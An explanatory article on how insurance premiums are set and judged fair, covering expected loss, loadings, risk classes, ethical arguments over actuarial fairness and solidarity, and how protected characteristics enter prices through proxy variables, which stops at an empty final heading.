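# Fair premiums in insurance pricing: when a premium is too high or too low for the person who pays it

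## How a premium is set and what it can be compared with

An insurance premium is the price a policyholder pays an insurer to take over the cost of certain misfortunes, such as a car crash or a house fire, for a fixed period, usually a year. Insurers charge different people different premiums for the same cover, mainly because they expect some people to cost them more than others. Whether someone pays too much depends on what the premium is compared with, and people who argue about insurance prices often make different comparisons without saying so.

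### From claims to a premium

An insurer sells a policy before it knows what the customer will cost, and for any single customer that cost is close to unpredictable. *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) uses an insurer's records of about 768,000 vehicles in Québec from 2016 and 2017. About 97% of the records had no claim for damage in an accident that was the driver's fault. The average cost was still roughly $190 per vehicle a year, because a few vehicles cost far more than that.

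Pricing starts from a policyholder's *expected loss*, the average claims cost that the insurer predicts for that person over the policy period. In its simplest form, it is the average number of claims per policy (the frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (the severity). Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, give an example in which 2,000,000 one-year policies produce 100,000 claims costing $300 million in total. The frequency is 100,000 / 2,000,000, or 5%, and the severity is $300 million / 100,000, or $3,000. The expected loss is therefore 5% × $3,000 = $150 per policy.

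Pooling makes $150 an acceptable price for something that will cost either nothing or thousands. Suppose every claim costs exactly $3,000. The standard deviation of one driver's yearly cost (the usual measure of how far outcomes stray from their average) is about $654, more than four times the expected loss. For the average cost per driver in a pool of 10,000 such drivers whose accidents are independent, it is about $6.50. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) points out that pooling removes most of the uncertainty without changing each member's expected loss. This is the law of large numbers, and the textbook chapter *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations* gives it as the reason for using the expected loss as the baseline for a price.

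The premium also has to cover the insurer's other costs. The *loading* is whatever the insurer adds to the expected loss for expenses, profit or commercial reasons. In a second example from Werner and Modlin, claims and the cost of settling them average $180 per policy, and issuing a policy costs a fixed $20. A further 15% of the premium goes on expenses that rise with the premium, such as premium taxes, and the insurer aims for a profit of 5% of the premium. Because the last two items are shares of the premium itself, the insurer has to solve for it:

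P = 180 + 20 + 0.20P, so 0.80P = 200 and P = $250.

The variable expenses account for $37.50 of that $250, and profit for $12.50. The *loss ratio* is claims paid divided by premiums received. Here it is 72% if the settlement costs count as claims.

Loadings can make some customers pay too much and others too little, even when every expected loss is exactly right. Some insurers charge the fixed $20 for paperwork as a percentage too, at 8% of each premium. The average customer still pays $250, but a customer with an expected cost of $135 pays $187.50 instead of the correct $193.75, and one with an expected cost of $225 pays $312.50 instead of $306.25. Customers with higher expected costs therefore cover some of the paperwork costs of those with lower ones.

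Commercial loadings can make the price on a customer's bill differ from the *technical price*, which is what actuaries call a price built up from costs. Fahrenwaldt, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness*, note that insurers can also use models of demand to estimate how customers respond to a price, then choose the most profitable price given those responses. Frees and Huang describe one familiar result, which is that insurers often charge renewing customers more than new customers with the same risk.

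### Classes, factors and protected characteristics

Nobody can observe a person's expected loss. A driver with a 5% chance of a claim each year has a 77% chance of going five years without one, and a driver with a 10% chance each year still has a 59% chance of doing so. An insurer therefore learns only a little from five claim-free years about which of these risks a driver has.

When one person's record is too thin to support an estimate of their expected loss, insurers use evidence from similar people. A *risk class* is a group of policyholders whom the insurer treats as having the same expected loss, and a *rating factor* is a variable the insurer uses to set the premium, such as age, territory or vehicle type. Insurers typically start from a base rate and adjust it up or down for each factor. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance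 Ratemaking* (1988) allows actuaries to use the combined experience of similar risks when an individual's own record is insufficient, and it treats the resulting rate as an estimate of the cost of each individual in the class. The society, a professional body for actuaries who work on car, home and business cover, withdrew the statement in 2020 and reinstated it in 2021 for pricing under US regulation.

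The Actuarial Standards Board, in *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), asks US actuaries to balance two aims when deciding how finely to divide customers into classes. Members of a class should have similar expected outcomes, which the board calls homogeneity, and the class should be large enough to support reliable estimates, which it calls credibility. These aims conflict because dividing classes further makes the members of each class more alike but also makes each class smaller. The definitions still applied in 2025, when a task force was drafting a revision, according to the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

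"Your expected loss" always means the expected loss of people who match you on the variables the insurer uses. If the insurer adds a variable, the figure can change even if nothing about you has changed.

A *protected characteristic* is a trait on which law or social norms prohibit or restrict differences in price. These traits vary by place, and Côté and colleagues give as examples gender in Europe, race in Texas, religion in California and credit score in Ontario. No statistical test determines which traits are protected. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, take the split between protected and other variables as given from outside the model, and Frees and Huang likewise treat it as a choice for society, in which actuaries are only one of the groups with a say. Frees and Huang use "discrimination" neutrally, to mean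 any different treatment of different groups, justified or not. In that sense all pricing by risk class discriminates, and the dispute is about which kinds are acceptable.

### One price for all, or a price for each

At one extreme, an insurer can charge everybody the same. This is *community rating* in its strict form: one flat premium, equal to the average expected loss of the pool plus loadings. Private car insurance began with flat rates in the late nineteenth century. At the other extreme, the insurer charges each person according to the most accurate prediction it can make from all variables, protected ones included. This is the *best-estimate premium*. With Y for the claims cost, X for the permitted variables and D for the protected characteristic, Lindholm and colleagues write it as

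μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D],

the average of Y among people who share the same X and D. No other prediction from X and D has a smaller average squared error.

Even at this second extreme, customers still share the risk that comes from luck. Two drivers with the same X and D pay the same premium even if only one of them crashes. Côté and colleagues go further and imagine an insurer that could foresee the amount and date of every claim. It might charge each customer exactly the discounted cost of their own future claims, in which case it is hard to see what the customer would be buying.

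A flat premium spreads the cost of bad luck among the people who pay it. When their expected losses differ, it also creates a *cross-subsidy*, a transfer in which one group pays more than its expected losses and another pays less. Some people want that transfer and call it *solidarity*, the deliberate sharing of costs between people whose expected losses differ. Others favor *actuarial fairness*, the standard that each premium should equal the expected loss of the person or class that pays it.

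Whether a flat premium can last depends on what rival insurers may do. Werner and Modlin imagine two insurers, each with 25,000 high-risk customers who cost $230 a year and 25,000 low-risk customers who cost $130. One charges everyone the average, $180, and the other charges each group what it costs. At first the flat-rate insurer breaks even, because its low-risk customers overpay by $1.25 million and its high-risk customers underpay by the same amount. Then one customer in ten shops around each year and takes the cheaper offer. After a year the flat-rate insurer has 27,500 high-risk customers and 22,500 low-risk ones, and it loses $250,000. It raises its price to $185, which drives away more of the low-risk customers. By the fifth year it charges $197.20, has 35,238 high-risk customers, and still loses money.

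Actuaries call this *adverse selection*, the tendency of higher-risk people to buy more cover (here, from one particular insurer) when the price does not reflect their risk. The board points to the nineteenth-century assessment societies, which sold life insurance at rates that did not vary with age, and failed. But the spiral in the textbook example can happen only if low-risk customers can leave. If the law makes every insurer charge the same flat price and makes everyone buy cover, low-risk customers cannot escape the cross-subsidy by switching. Werner and Modlin say the speed of the process depends on how much customers know and care about rival prices.

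### A worked example

A pool of 1,000 drivers makes the two extremes easy to compare. Half of the drivers belong to group A and half to group B, and group is a protected characteristic. Besides group, the insurer knows only whether each driver lives in the city or the country, which it may use freely. Of the 500 city drivers, 100 belong to A and 400 to B, and of the 500 country drivers, 400 belong to A and 100 to B. Living in the city adds 100 to a driver's expected loss, and so does belonging to group B. Why B drivers cost more does not affect the arithmetic. The premiums include no loadings.

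| Drivers | Number | Expected loss | Best-estimate premium | Flat premium | Flat premium minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, country | 400 | 200 | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| A, city | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| B, country | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| B, city | 400 | 400 | 400 | 300 | −100 |

Expected losses for the whole pool are 300,000, or 300 per driver. Both sets of premiums raise exactly that sum but divide it differently among the drivers. Under the flat premium, the country A drivers together pay 40,000 more than their expected losses, and the city B drivers pay 40,000 less than theirs. The other 200 drivers pay 300 either way.

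### Four comparisons

The most direct test of a premium is to compare it with the person's *own expected loss*, as actuarial fairness does. Someone who pays more than that contributes to other people's claims or to the insurer's expenses and profit, and someone who pays less receives a subsidy. The weakness of this test is that a person's "own" expected loss depends on how the insurer classifies customers. A high-risk customer in Werner and Modlin's market who pays $180 seems to pay exactly the right price if the insurer has not separated high from low risks, but once it has, the same premium is $50 below the customer's expected loss.

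A premium can also be compared with *what others of equal risk pay*. This often gives a different result from comparing it with expected cost. The customer who pays $250 for an expected cost of $180 pays $70 more than that cost, but if everyone with the same risk pays $250, that customer is treated the same as the others. If the insurer instead charges $280 on renewal and $250 to new customers with the same risk, renewing customers pay $30 more even though their expected cost is the same.

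The third yardstick is *the price without the influence of the protected characteristic*, which is what a B driver would pay if group did not affect the price. Nobody has ever been charged that price, so someone has to construct it, and there is more than one way to do so.

The last comparison is with *the pool average*. In the example, a person who pays more than 300 pays more than an equal share, whatever the reason. People who care mainly about solidarity or about whether everyone can afford cover tend to use this comparison. Defenders of actuarial fairness see a premium above the average as simply the cost of a higher risk.

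A group B driver in the country has a best-estimate premium of 300. This equals the driver's own expected loss, the pool average, and the premium paid by group A drivers in the city, who have the same expected loss. By these measures the premium is not too high. But a group A driver in the country pays 200, and the whole difference is due to group. If the insurer ignored group and charged all country drivers any weighted average of the two premiums, the B driver would pay less than 300, so the current premium is a disadvantage on the third comparison.

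Under the flat premium, the B driver still pays 300 but no longer has a complaint, because an A driver next door now pays 300 too. The third comparison is therefore about the rule used to set premiums, which cannot be seen from a single premium.

People can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether 300 is fair for this driver. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues observe that the parties to such disputes may agree on the data and differ over its legal, ethical or social meaning.

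### Why more data makes the question sharper

Larger datasets and machine learning make pricing more individual. Older methods relied on class averages, and adding variables soon left too few people in each class. Côté and colleagues used 16 variables in addition to credit score. If each had only two values, they would define 65,536 classes, with about a dozen of the 768,000 vehicles in each and, at the Québec claim rate, fewer than one claim per class on average. Class averages are useless with so few claims, but a statistical model can still make a prediction for every combination because it uses data from all the classes at once. Predicted risks, and therefore premiums, then vary more between customers. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues worry that highly individual rates will make cover unaffordable for some high-risk customers.

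More variables also make it harder to keep a protected characteristic out of the premium. In the worked example, territory alone predicts a driver's group correctly four times out of five. In real data, location can indicate ethnicity, and occupation can indicate gender. Côté and colleagues warn that the more variables there are, the more likely it is that some combination of them reveals the trait. According to Lindholm and colleagues, deleting the trait from the data does not solve this, because a complex model can infer it from the remaining variables as a side effect of learning to predict claims.

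## Ethical arguments about what makes a premium fair

Actuaries use the word "fair" in their name for one of the four comparisons, the one between a premium and the payer's own expected loss. But an expected loss is a statistic, and showing that a price based on it is fair takes an ethical argument. The oldest version of that argument was about exchange in general.

### From fair exchange to the expected loss

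Heras, Pradier and Teira, in *What was fair in actuarial fairness?* (2020), trace actuarial fairness to Aristotle. If two people have equal claims to something but hold unequal shares, a and b, Aristotle's remedy is to give each the mean, (a + b)/2. Medieval theologians then asked how this applied to *aleatory contracts*, in which an uncertain event decides who gains and who loses. Domingo de Soto, a Dominican, answered in 1556 that partners should split the proceeds equally only if they ran equal risks, and otherwise in proportion to their risks. This also meant that insurance did not break the ban on usury. An insurer could lose money and so could fairly charge for the risk, whereas a lender took no risk if the borrower had to repay whatever happened.

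Christiaan Huygens expressed the principle in arithmetic in 1657. Suppose two gamblers break off a game in which each has an even chance of ending up with 20 or 80, and two newcomers want to take their places. Each newcomer pays x, and the winner takes the pot of 2x but gives 20 to the loser. The new game matches the old one if the winner keeps 80, so 2x − 20 = 80 and x = (80 + 20)/2 = 50. This is both the fair price of a seat and the expected value of the game. Huygens got the one-half in this formula from having two players on identical terms, rather than by starting from a probability.

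Insurance has no such symmetry, so the odds have to come from another source. The Dutch statesman Jan de Witt, pricing life annuities in 1671, derived them from an imagined bargain between a person of 40 and a person of 58. If the older one dies within six months, the younger inherits 2,000 florins, and if the younger one dies in that time, the older inherits 3,000. If neither thinks this is a bad deal, the older person must be one and a half times as likely to die as the younger. Edmond Halley instead used death records from the city of Breslau. In 1693 he put the odds against dying within a year at 100 to 1 for a man of 20 and 38 to 1 for a man of 50. Heras and colleagues call Halley's approach objectivist and de Witt's Domatian, after the French jurist Jean Domat, who held in 1689 that a bargain about an uncertain event is just when both parties are equally uncertain about it.

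Under the objectivist approach, each person was supposed to have one right price, but the many mortality tables in existence by the early nineteenth century gave different results. Depending on the table, a child of six could expect to live another 19 years or another 48, and the highest price for an annuity on that child's life was 80% above the lowest. Some of the gap reflected real differences between places and periods, but the seller still had to choose a table for each buyer. British life insurers adopted common tables only in the 1880s. Even those tables described certain healthy white men, and the companies charged everyone else more than their risk warranted.

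*Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), by Kenneth Arrow, made the modern term "actuarially fair" common in economics. A health insurance premium is actuarially fair if it equals the buyer's expected medical costs. Arrow shows that anyone who dislikes risk gains by buying insurance at that price, and would still buy it at a somewhat higher one. "Fair" here is a statistical term, much as it is in "a fair coin", so calling the higher price "actuarially unfair" is not a moral criticism. The amount charged above expected costs, known as the loading, may simply pay for administration.

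### The case for charging people their expected loss

Those who defend the technical term as a moral one usually appeal to equality in exchange and to the wrongness of forced transfers. If a driver's expected loss is 200, a promise to pay their claims is worth 200 on average before anyone knows who will crash, so a premium of 200 is an equal exchange. If the insurer instead charges 300, as it does to the country A drivers under the flat rate in the pool of 1,000, 100 of that goes toward other people's claims, and nobody asked these drivers whether they wanted to give it.

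Clifford and Iuculano, two defenders of the insurance industry, used this argument in 1987 against banning HIV tests for applicants. They said a ban would be unfair to low-risk customers, who would have to pay for high-risk ones. Daniels (1990), in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, points out that this answers one charge of injustice with another, and that it relies on an unstated premise that people are entitled to profit from any trait they happen to have, including a low risk of disease. Hardly anyone accepts that premise in general. US law, for example, forbids employers to reward workers for their race or sex, even where the market would. So someone who wants to treat good health as a personal asset has to explain why health is different.

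Daniels concedes that this does not refute the premise. An insurer can also make the weaker claim that pricing by risk is permissible though not obligatory. But that claim holds only if the public and private systems together still get people the care they are owed, and insurers had hoped to avoid debating whether they do. Heath (2007), in *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting*, rejects the three main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust, but he also thinks the two usual defenses go too far, because they would give insurers more freedom than most other businesses have. He defends a limited right to price by risk, with exceptions where other important social goods are at stake.

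One problem with the appeal to equal exchange is that, in most markets, people think a price can be fair even if it differs from the cost of serving that particular buyer. In *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, Landes (2015) asks in what sense actuarial fairness is about fairness at all, and says that it raises the question of how to divide the gains and burdens of social cooperation.

An example in *The Normative Foundations of (Social) Insurance* (Landes, 2013) shows what people gain by pooling risk. Ten merchants each send out a ship with $1,000 of goods, and each faces a 10% chance of losing it. Alone, a merchant ends up with $1,000 or nothing. If each pays $100 into a fund and one ship sinks, all ten end up with $900. Their total is $9,000 with or without the fund, so they gain security, which no merchant could have produced alone. Charging each person their own expected loss is one rule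 for sharing the burdens of such an arrangement, and it has to be justified against other rules.

Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, argues on egalitarian grounds for risk-based pricing over a flat rate. He compares how much each customer gains from being insured, which is the most they would have paid for cover minus what they did pay. Suppose every driver in the pool of 1,000 would pay up to 60% more than their expected loss. A country A driver would then pay up to 320, and a city B driver up to 640. At the flat rate of 300, they gain 20 and 340. At risk-based prices of 200 and 400, they gain 120 and 240, which is much closer to equal.

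This argument assumes that high-risk people value cover more, and that fairness in insurance concerns only the gains made inside the pool. It does not assume that anyone deserves their low risk. A city B driver gains more from the flat rate partly because going uninsured would be much worse for them. Someone who thinks the driver should get help for exactly that reason will not be persuaded by an argument for dividing the gains more equally.

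### Whose expected loss?

All of these arguments depend on each person having an expected loss to be charged for. Suppose that 100 B drivers live in the country, and that the 50 who drive least have an average loss of 240 while the other 50 have an average loss of 360. The insurer can put one of the 50 who drive least in any of five classes, depending on the variables it uses.

| Variables used | The driver's class | Average loss in the class |
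|---|---|---|
| None | All 1,000 drivers | 300 |
| Territory | 500 country drivers | 220 |
| Group | 500 B drivers | 380 |
| Territory and group | 100 B drivers in the country | 300 |
| Territory, group and mileage | 50 low-mileage B drivers in the country | 240 |

Every figure in the last column is a correct average. Everyone belongs to many classes, and the probability assigned to one person depends on which class is used. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

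The most detailed class with enough data gives the most accurate prediction, which is a good reason to use it. If an insurer knows that B drivers in the country cost 300, it cannot defend 220 as the best estimate for one of them. But comparing accuracy does not always settle which class to use. In this pool, territory alone and group alone predict claims with the same average squared error, yet one gives the driver 220 and the other 380. Adding detail also has no natural stopping point, and eventually the class contains one person, whose few years of claims are too few to give a meaningful average.

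Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, use a formula that shows what happens as insurers add variables. Let Y be the claims cost and Θ a variable that would capture each person's risk perfectly. Then

Var[Y] = E[Var[Y | Θ]] + Var[E[Y | Θ]].

The first term on the right is the variation due to luck, which the insurer bears. The second is the variation in expected losses, which policyholders bear through different premiums. Nobody observes Θ, so insurers use the variables they have. If every claim costs 3,000 and no driver makes more than one, the total variance in the pool is 810,000. Territory and group together account for 8,000 of it, or about 1%. Adding mileage for the country B drivers raises that to 8,360. The change is tiny for the insurer, but those drivers now pay 240 or 360 instead of 300, because a difference that was previously treated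 as luck is now treated as part of each driver's own risk.

So there is no single fair price that each person is owed. A more modest version of actuarial fairness can still be defended, in which insurers charge each class its expected loss once people have agreed which variables may define the classes. Baumann and Loi (2023) defend a related idea, sufficiency, which compares losses across groups among people who pay the same premium. But the modest version needs a separate argument for the choice of variables, because what counts as a person's "own risk" depends on which facts about her are considered.

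### An average for the insurer, a single price for the customer

An insurer mainly needs its total premiums to cover its total expected claims. If the 100 B drivers in the country pay 300 each, the resulting 30,000 covers their expected claims, even though half of them pay 60 too much and half pay 60 too little. The class average is therefore the correct figure for keeping the insurer solvent. This does not show that 300 is a fair price for each driver, because a flat premium for the whole pool would also cover the claims.

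*Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2023) collects several statements about the gap between a group's risk and a person's. The French historian of insurance François Ewald wrote that strictly speaking there is "no such thing as an individual risk", because a risk can be calculated only across a population. Thiery and Van Schoubroeck describe risk classification as assuming that people match the average of their group. *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras, Pradier and Teira, 2024) adds that expected losses are a sound guide for a company with many customers, while most customers make only a few insurance decisions in a lifetime. It is not obvious why customers should also judge a price by expected losses.

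The insurer can reasonably reply that the class average of 300 is the best evidence available about this driver, because a driver who knows only their class has no better estimate either. The complaint is stronger when the driver knows something that the insurer ignores, such as that they drive half as much as their neighbors.

This criticism of class averages can support opposite reforms. The low-mileage driver wants finer classes. Someone else may conclude that if averaging over people who differ is unavoidable, the size of the group is a choice, and it could just as well be the whole pool.

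### Should people pay for risks they did not choose?

One way to decide which variables should affect a premium is to ask what people can control. Barry and Charpentier connect this to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between *option luck*, which follows from a choice such as taking up a dangerous hobby, and *brute luck*, which does not, as with an inherited disease. On this view, an insurer may charge for the hobby, but the community should share the cost of the disease. Actuarial fairness, by contrast, treats both the same as long as they predict claims.

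The distinction is appealing in easy cases but hard to apply to disputed ones. Smoking looks like a choice, but in 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic makeup might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Fisher was wrong about the cause of the cancer, but if he had been right, smokers would have had a claim to protection from higher premiums. Barry and Charpentier also point to homes in areas exposed to natural disasters. Some owners chose to live there for the view, while others could not afford anywhere safer, and an insurer cannot tell which from the address alone.

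Banning insurers from using factors people didn't choose can also hurt the people the ban was meant to help. Suppose a poor family's house would cost $150,000 to rebuild and, because of its location, has a 1% chance of burning down each year. A rich family's house would cost $1,000,000 to rebuild and is in a place where the chance is 0.2%. Neither family chose its house. Their expected yearly losses are $1,500 and $2,000. If the insurer may use neither location nor rebuilding cost, it charges both families $1,750, and the poor family pays $250 more than it would if the insurer could use both. To avoid this, a regulator would have to ban location and permit rebuilding cost, but it would then be selecting factors by whom they help rather than by whether people control them.

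Insurers can also charge for a risk without blaming the customer for it. Fröhlich and Williamson distinguish being responsible for a risk from being held responsible for it. A company may charge more for a house without a burglar alarm to give owners a reason to install one, or because its low-risk customers would otherwise leave.

A defender of the responsibility argument can admit that control comes in degrees but maintain that some cases are clear, such as a gene for a fatal disease, which nobody chooses. Who should bear the cost is a harder question. Other policyholders did not choose their genes either, and some of them are poor. Someone can believe that society owes help to people with bad luck but deny that other buyers of the same kind of policy should provide it.

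### Three kinds of solidarity

Supporters of solidarity do not all want the same transfers. *That's Not Fair* (2025), a study of disaster insurance, describes "solidarity fairness" as pooling the premiums of many to pay for the losses of a few. By that description, insurance priced strictly by risk also counts as solidarity. The sociologists Lehtonen and Liukko, whose terms Fröhlich and Williamson adopt, make finer distinctions.

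*Chance solidarity*, present in any insurance pool, is sharing between people with the same expected loss, some of whom turn out to be unlucky. *Risk solidarity* is sharing between people whose expected losses differ. In the pool of 1,000, the flat premium adds risk solidarity by moving 40,000 from the country A drivers to the city B drivers. *Income solidarity* makes premiums depend on what people earn, and Fröhlich and Williamson regard it as closer to a tax than to insurance.

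Risk solidarity ignores whether the people who pay extra can afford it. A country A driver pays an extra 100 even if they are poorer than every city B driver in the pool. Income solidarity avoids this problem, but somebody has to collect information about incomes and force better-off people to stay in the pool, which is easier for a government than for an insurer.

Arrow gives the best defense of risk solidarity. He agrees that equal premiums redistribute income from people who are seldom ill to people who are often ill, but adds that this can be seen as insurance with a longer time horizon. Suppose that 20-year-olds all face the same 10% chance of developing a condition that will raise their expected medical costs from $2,000 a year to $12,000. Once it is clear who has the condition, risk-based premiums are $12,000 for those who have it and $2,000 for everyone else. At 20, though, everyone's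 expected yearly cost for the later period is 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $12,000 = $3,000. A flat premium of $3,000 is therefore actuarially fair for a contract that also insures people against becoming a bad risk.

So whether a payment is a subsidy or a fair premium depends on when the contract begins, which is a serious problem for anyone who rejects every flat premium as a forced transfer. But this defense of flat premiums works only if healthy people cannot leave when they learn that they are healthy, and it doesn't cover people born with a condition, because they were never without it. Including them requires imagining a contract that people would have made without knowing their own traits, which is how the philosopher John Rawls derived principles of justice. Critics of Rawls's method will object here too that people never actually made such a contract.

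### A price agreed in equal ignorance

Heras and colleagues (2024) argue that fairness should rest on real contracts. They revive Domat's idea and argue that a price is fair if the parties agree on it while equally uncertain about the insured event, with neither hiding anything relevant. The price does not have to be compared with an expected loss. Domat's example was a group of childless friends who pay into a fund for the dowries of any daughters they may have. Those who have only sons get nothing back, but they have no complaint, because when they joined nobody knew who would have daughters.

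The same three authors' history describes a dispute that shows how far this departs from actuarial fairness. A pension fund for widows opened in Hanover in 1767 and enrolled more than 5,000 couples, whose contributions depended on age and a mortality table. Experts warned that the calculations were wrong. In the early 1780s many subscribers stopped paying and complained that the fund had cheated them by miscalculating the price. The widows already drawing pensions replied that the subscribers had knowingly entered an insecure bargain. Jurists from Leipzig sided with the widows, reasoning that the length of a human life was completely uncertain for everyone involved.

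Landes doubts that customers can make this kind of agreement properly. According to Heras and colleagues, he asks how customers are supposed to estimate their risks or know which class they belong to, and whether a price would still be fair if it rose with a customer's fear of loss. Heras and colleagues answer that experts disagree about the figures too. For example, forecasts of Japanese women's life expectancy in 2070 differ by 11 years. They also say that regulators keep insurers' estimates from differing too much and decide which rating factors are legitimate, so customers can compare prices without doing the mathematics.

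This answer weakens the account considerably. If customers can trust a price because a regulator has chosen the permitted factors well, the account needs a standard for choosing well, and equal uncertainty does not provide one. The account also has trouble distinguishing consent from need. Under this account, any lawful price that informed parties accept is fair, so a driver with an expected loss of 300 who accepts a premium of 600 has no complaint. But where the law requires drivers to be insured, that driver may have had little choice.

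Heras and colleagues test their view on the case of Ed Stein, an American who at 65, in good health, chose a subsidized private plan over traditional Medicare with a supplementary policy. Seven years later he had severe cancer, and his plan offered no good local specialist. Insurers had been required to sell him supplementary cover regardless of his health only during a six-month period, which had ended, and no company would now offer it at an affordable price. Heras and colleagues conclude that his exclusion was fair unless somebody had misled him. Stein himself said that such choices were "almost impossible to figure out", and if he is right, the exclusion fails their own test. Even if he is wrong, a supporter of risk solidarity will object, because his need for treatment does not depend on how well he understood the rules at 65.

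### What evidence can and cannot settle

The contractarian verdict depends on whether Stein understood the six-month rule, which is a question of fact. The responsibility argument also relies heavily on facts that research can establish, such as whether a habit causes a disease and whether families in a flood zone could have afforded to live elsewhere. The case for flat premiums as a way to help the poor depends on whether high-risk customers are poorer than low-risk ones, which will differ between car, home and health insurance. Claims data can show whether mileage predicts losses, and so whether a premium matches the average for the class an insurer has chosen.

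Claims data cannot show whether good health is an asset its owner may profit from, or whether a fair contract starts at birth, at 20 or on the day someone applies. It also cannot show whether insurance should equalize what people pay or what they gain. The reference-class problem is only partly factual. Data can show that 220 and 380 are both true averages for classes that contain the same driver, but not which class should set the driver's price.

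## How protected characteristics enter through permitted variables

If the law forbids an insurer to charge by group, the simplest response is to delete group from the data and predict losses from the remaining variables. In the pool of 1,000 drivers, the only remaining variable is territory, so the insurer charges each driver the average loss in their territory, which is 380 in the city and 220 in the country. Drivers from different groups in the same territory now pay the same premium. But group still affects both prices, as one line of algebra shows.

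### What deleting the characteristic does

The best-estimate premium, μ(X, D), predicts the claims cost Y from both the permitted variables X and the protected characteristic D. The *unaware premium* is μ(X) = E[Y | X], the most accurate prediction of loss from the permitted variables alone. Since the average over all city drivers is a weighted average of the averages for A and B drivers in the city, and likewise for any other X,

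μ(X) = Σ μ(X, d) P(D = d | X), summing over the groups d.

The unaware premium is therefore the best-estimate premium averaged over the groups, with each group weighted by how common it is among people with the same X. In the city 80% of drivers belong to B, and in the country 20% do:

city: 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 400 = 380

country: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 300 = 220.

The gap is 160, although living in the city adds only 100 to anyone's expected loss. The other 60 arises because city drivers are 60 percentage points more likely to belong to B, and B drivers' expected losses are 100 higher. An insurer that has never recorded anyone's group will still calculate 380 and 220, because those are the averages in its claims data.

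*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses 100,000 simulated health insurance customers to show how a permitted variable can act as a proxy for a protected one. Only women between 20 and 40 had costs from giving birth. Smoking had no effect on those costs, but 80% of the smokers were women. A neural network trained without the customers' sex therefore predicted higher birth costs for smokers.

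A protected characteristic D can enter the price through the permitted variables X only if X carries information about D and D still affects the expected loss once X is known. In an example by Lindholm and colleagues, one permitted variable has a correlation of 0.9 with D, so an insurer could guess D well. But the best-estimate and unaware premiums are identical, because the expected loss depends only on another permitted variable.

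### Fixing the weights

Since the trouble comes from weights that vary with X, Lindholm and colleagues replace them with weights that do not. Their *discrimination-free premium* is

h*(X) = Σ μ(X, d) P*(d),

where P*(d) is a set of weights that is the same for every policyholder. The obvious choice is each group's share of the whole portfolio, P(D = d). In the pool that is one half each, which gives (300 + 400)/2 = 350 in the city and (200 + 300)/2 = 250 in the country. The gap is now 100, exactly what living in the city adds to a driver's expected loss.

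The *proxy effect* is the part of a permitted factor's influence on price that comes from the factor's association with a protected characteristic. Here it is the unaware premium minus the discrimination-free premium, a difference Côté and colleagues call a policyholder's "proxy vulnerability".

| Drivers | Number | Expected loss | Unaware premium | Discrimination-free premium | Proxy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
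| A, country | 400 | 200 | 220 | 250 | −30 |
| A, city | 100 | 300 | 380 | 350 | +30 |
| B, country | 100 | 300 | 220 | 250 | −30 |
| B, city | 400 | 400 | 380 | 350 | +30 |

The two middle rows describe drivers with the same expected loss, 300. Under the unaware rule, the A driver in the city pays 380 and the B driver in the country pays 220. The A driver in the city overpays most, by 80, despite belonging to the group that is cheaper to insure, because he or she lives among B drivers. Most of the people who pay more because of the proxy effect are B drivers, but the effect works through the address, so it raises the premium of everyone in the city.

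The discrimination-free premium narrows the difference between these two drivers to 100, but it moves premiums further from expected losses overall. Every A driver pays 50 more than their expected loss and every B driver pays 50 less, a transfer of 25,000, compared with 16,000 under the unaware premium. A defender of actuarial fairness will consider this less fair. The reply is that a ban on pricing by group already requires A and B drivers to share the extra 100 that B drivers cost, and under the unaware premium many A drivers avoid most of their share because they live in the country.

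The method lets the insurer keep variables that are correlated with group. Lindholm and colleagues contrast a person's native language, which may predict claims mainly because it indicates race, with diabetes, which may be more common in some ethnic groups but also raises medical costs directly. If language affects predictions only by indicating race, averaging with fixed weights removes its effect on the price. Diabetes still affects the price to the extent that it predicts claims among people of the same race.

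### The same effect in a regression

Economists know this mechanism as *omitted-variable bias*. If a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the variables that remain absorb part of its effect. In the pool, the full equation is

expected loss = 200 + 100 × city + 100 × B,

where "city" and "B" equal 1 for drivers to whom they apply and 0 otherwise. Without B, the best-fitting equation is 220 + 160 × city. The coefficient on city has grown by the effect of B on losses (100) times the difference in the share of B drivers between city and country (0.6), which is 60.

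The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a remedy in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). They fit the equation with the protected characteristic included, so that leaving it out doesn't distort the other coefficients, and then predict with everyone's value of that characteristic set to the average. With B set to 0.5, the equation becomes 250 + 100 × city, which again gives 350 and 250. Lindholm and colleagues describe the procedure as essentially the same as theirs. Their paper adds a probabilistic justification and an analysis of the effect on the insurer's total income.

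Under the regression view, an analyst can also test for proxy effects by fitting the model with and without the protected characteristic and seeing how far the other coefficients move. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a draft Colorado rule of 2023 implicitly uses this logic, and the US Federal Trade Commission applied it in 2007 to check whether credit-based insurance scores were standing in for race and neighborhood income. A second test measures how well the permitted variables predict the protected characteristic. It depends less on the particular pricing model, but it shows only that a proxy effect is possible, because the characteristic might make no difference to losses.

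### Choosing the weights and raising enough money

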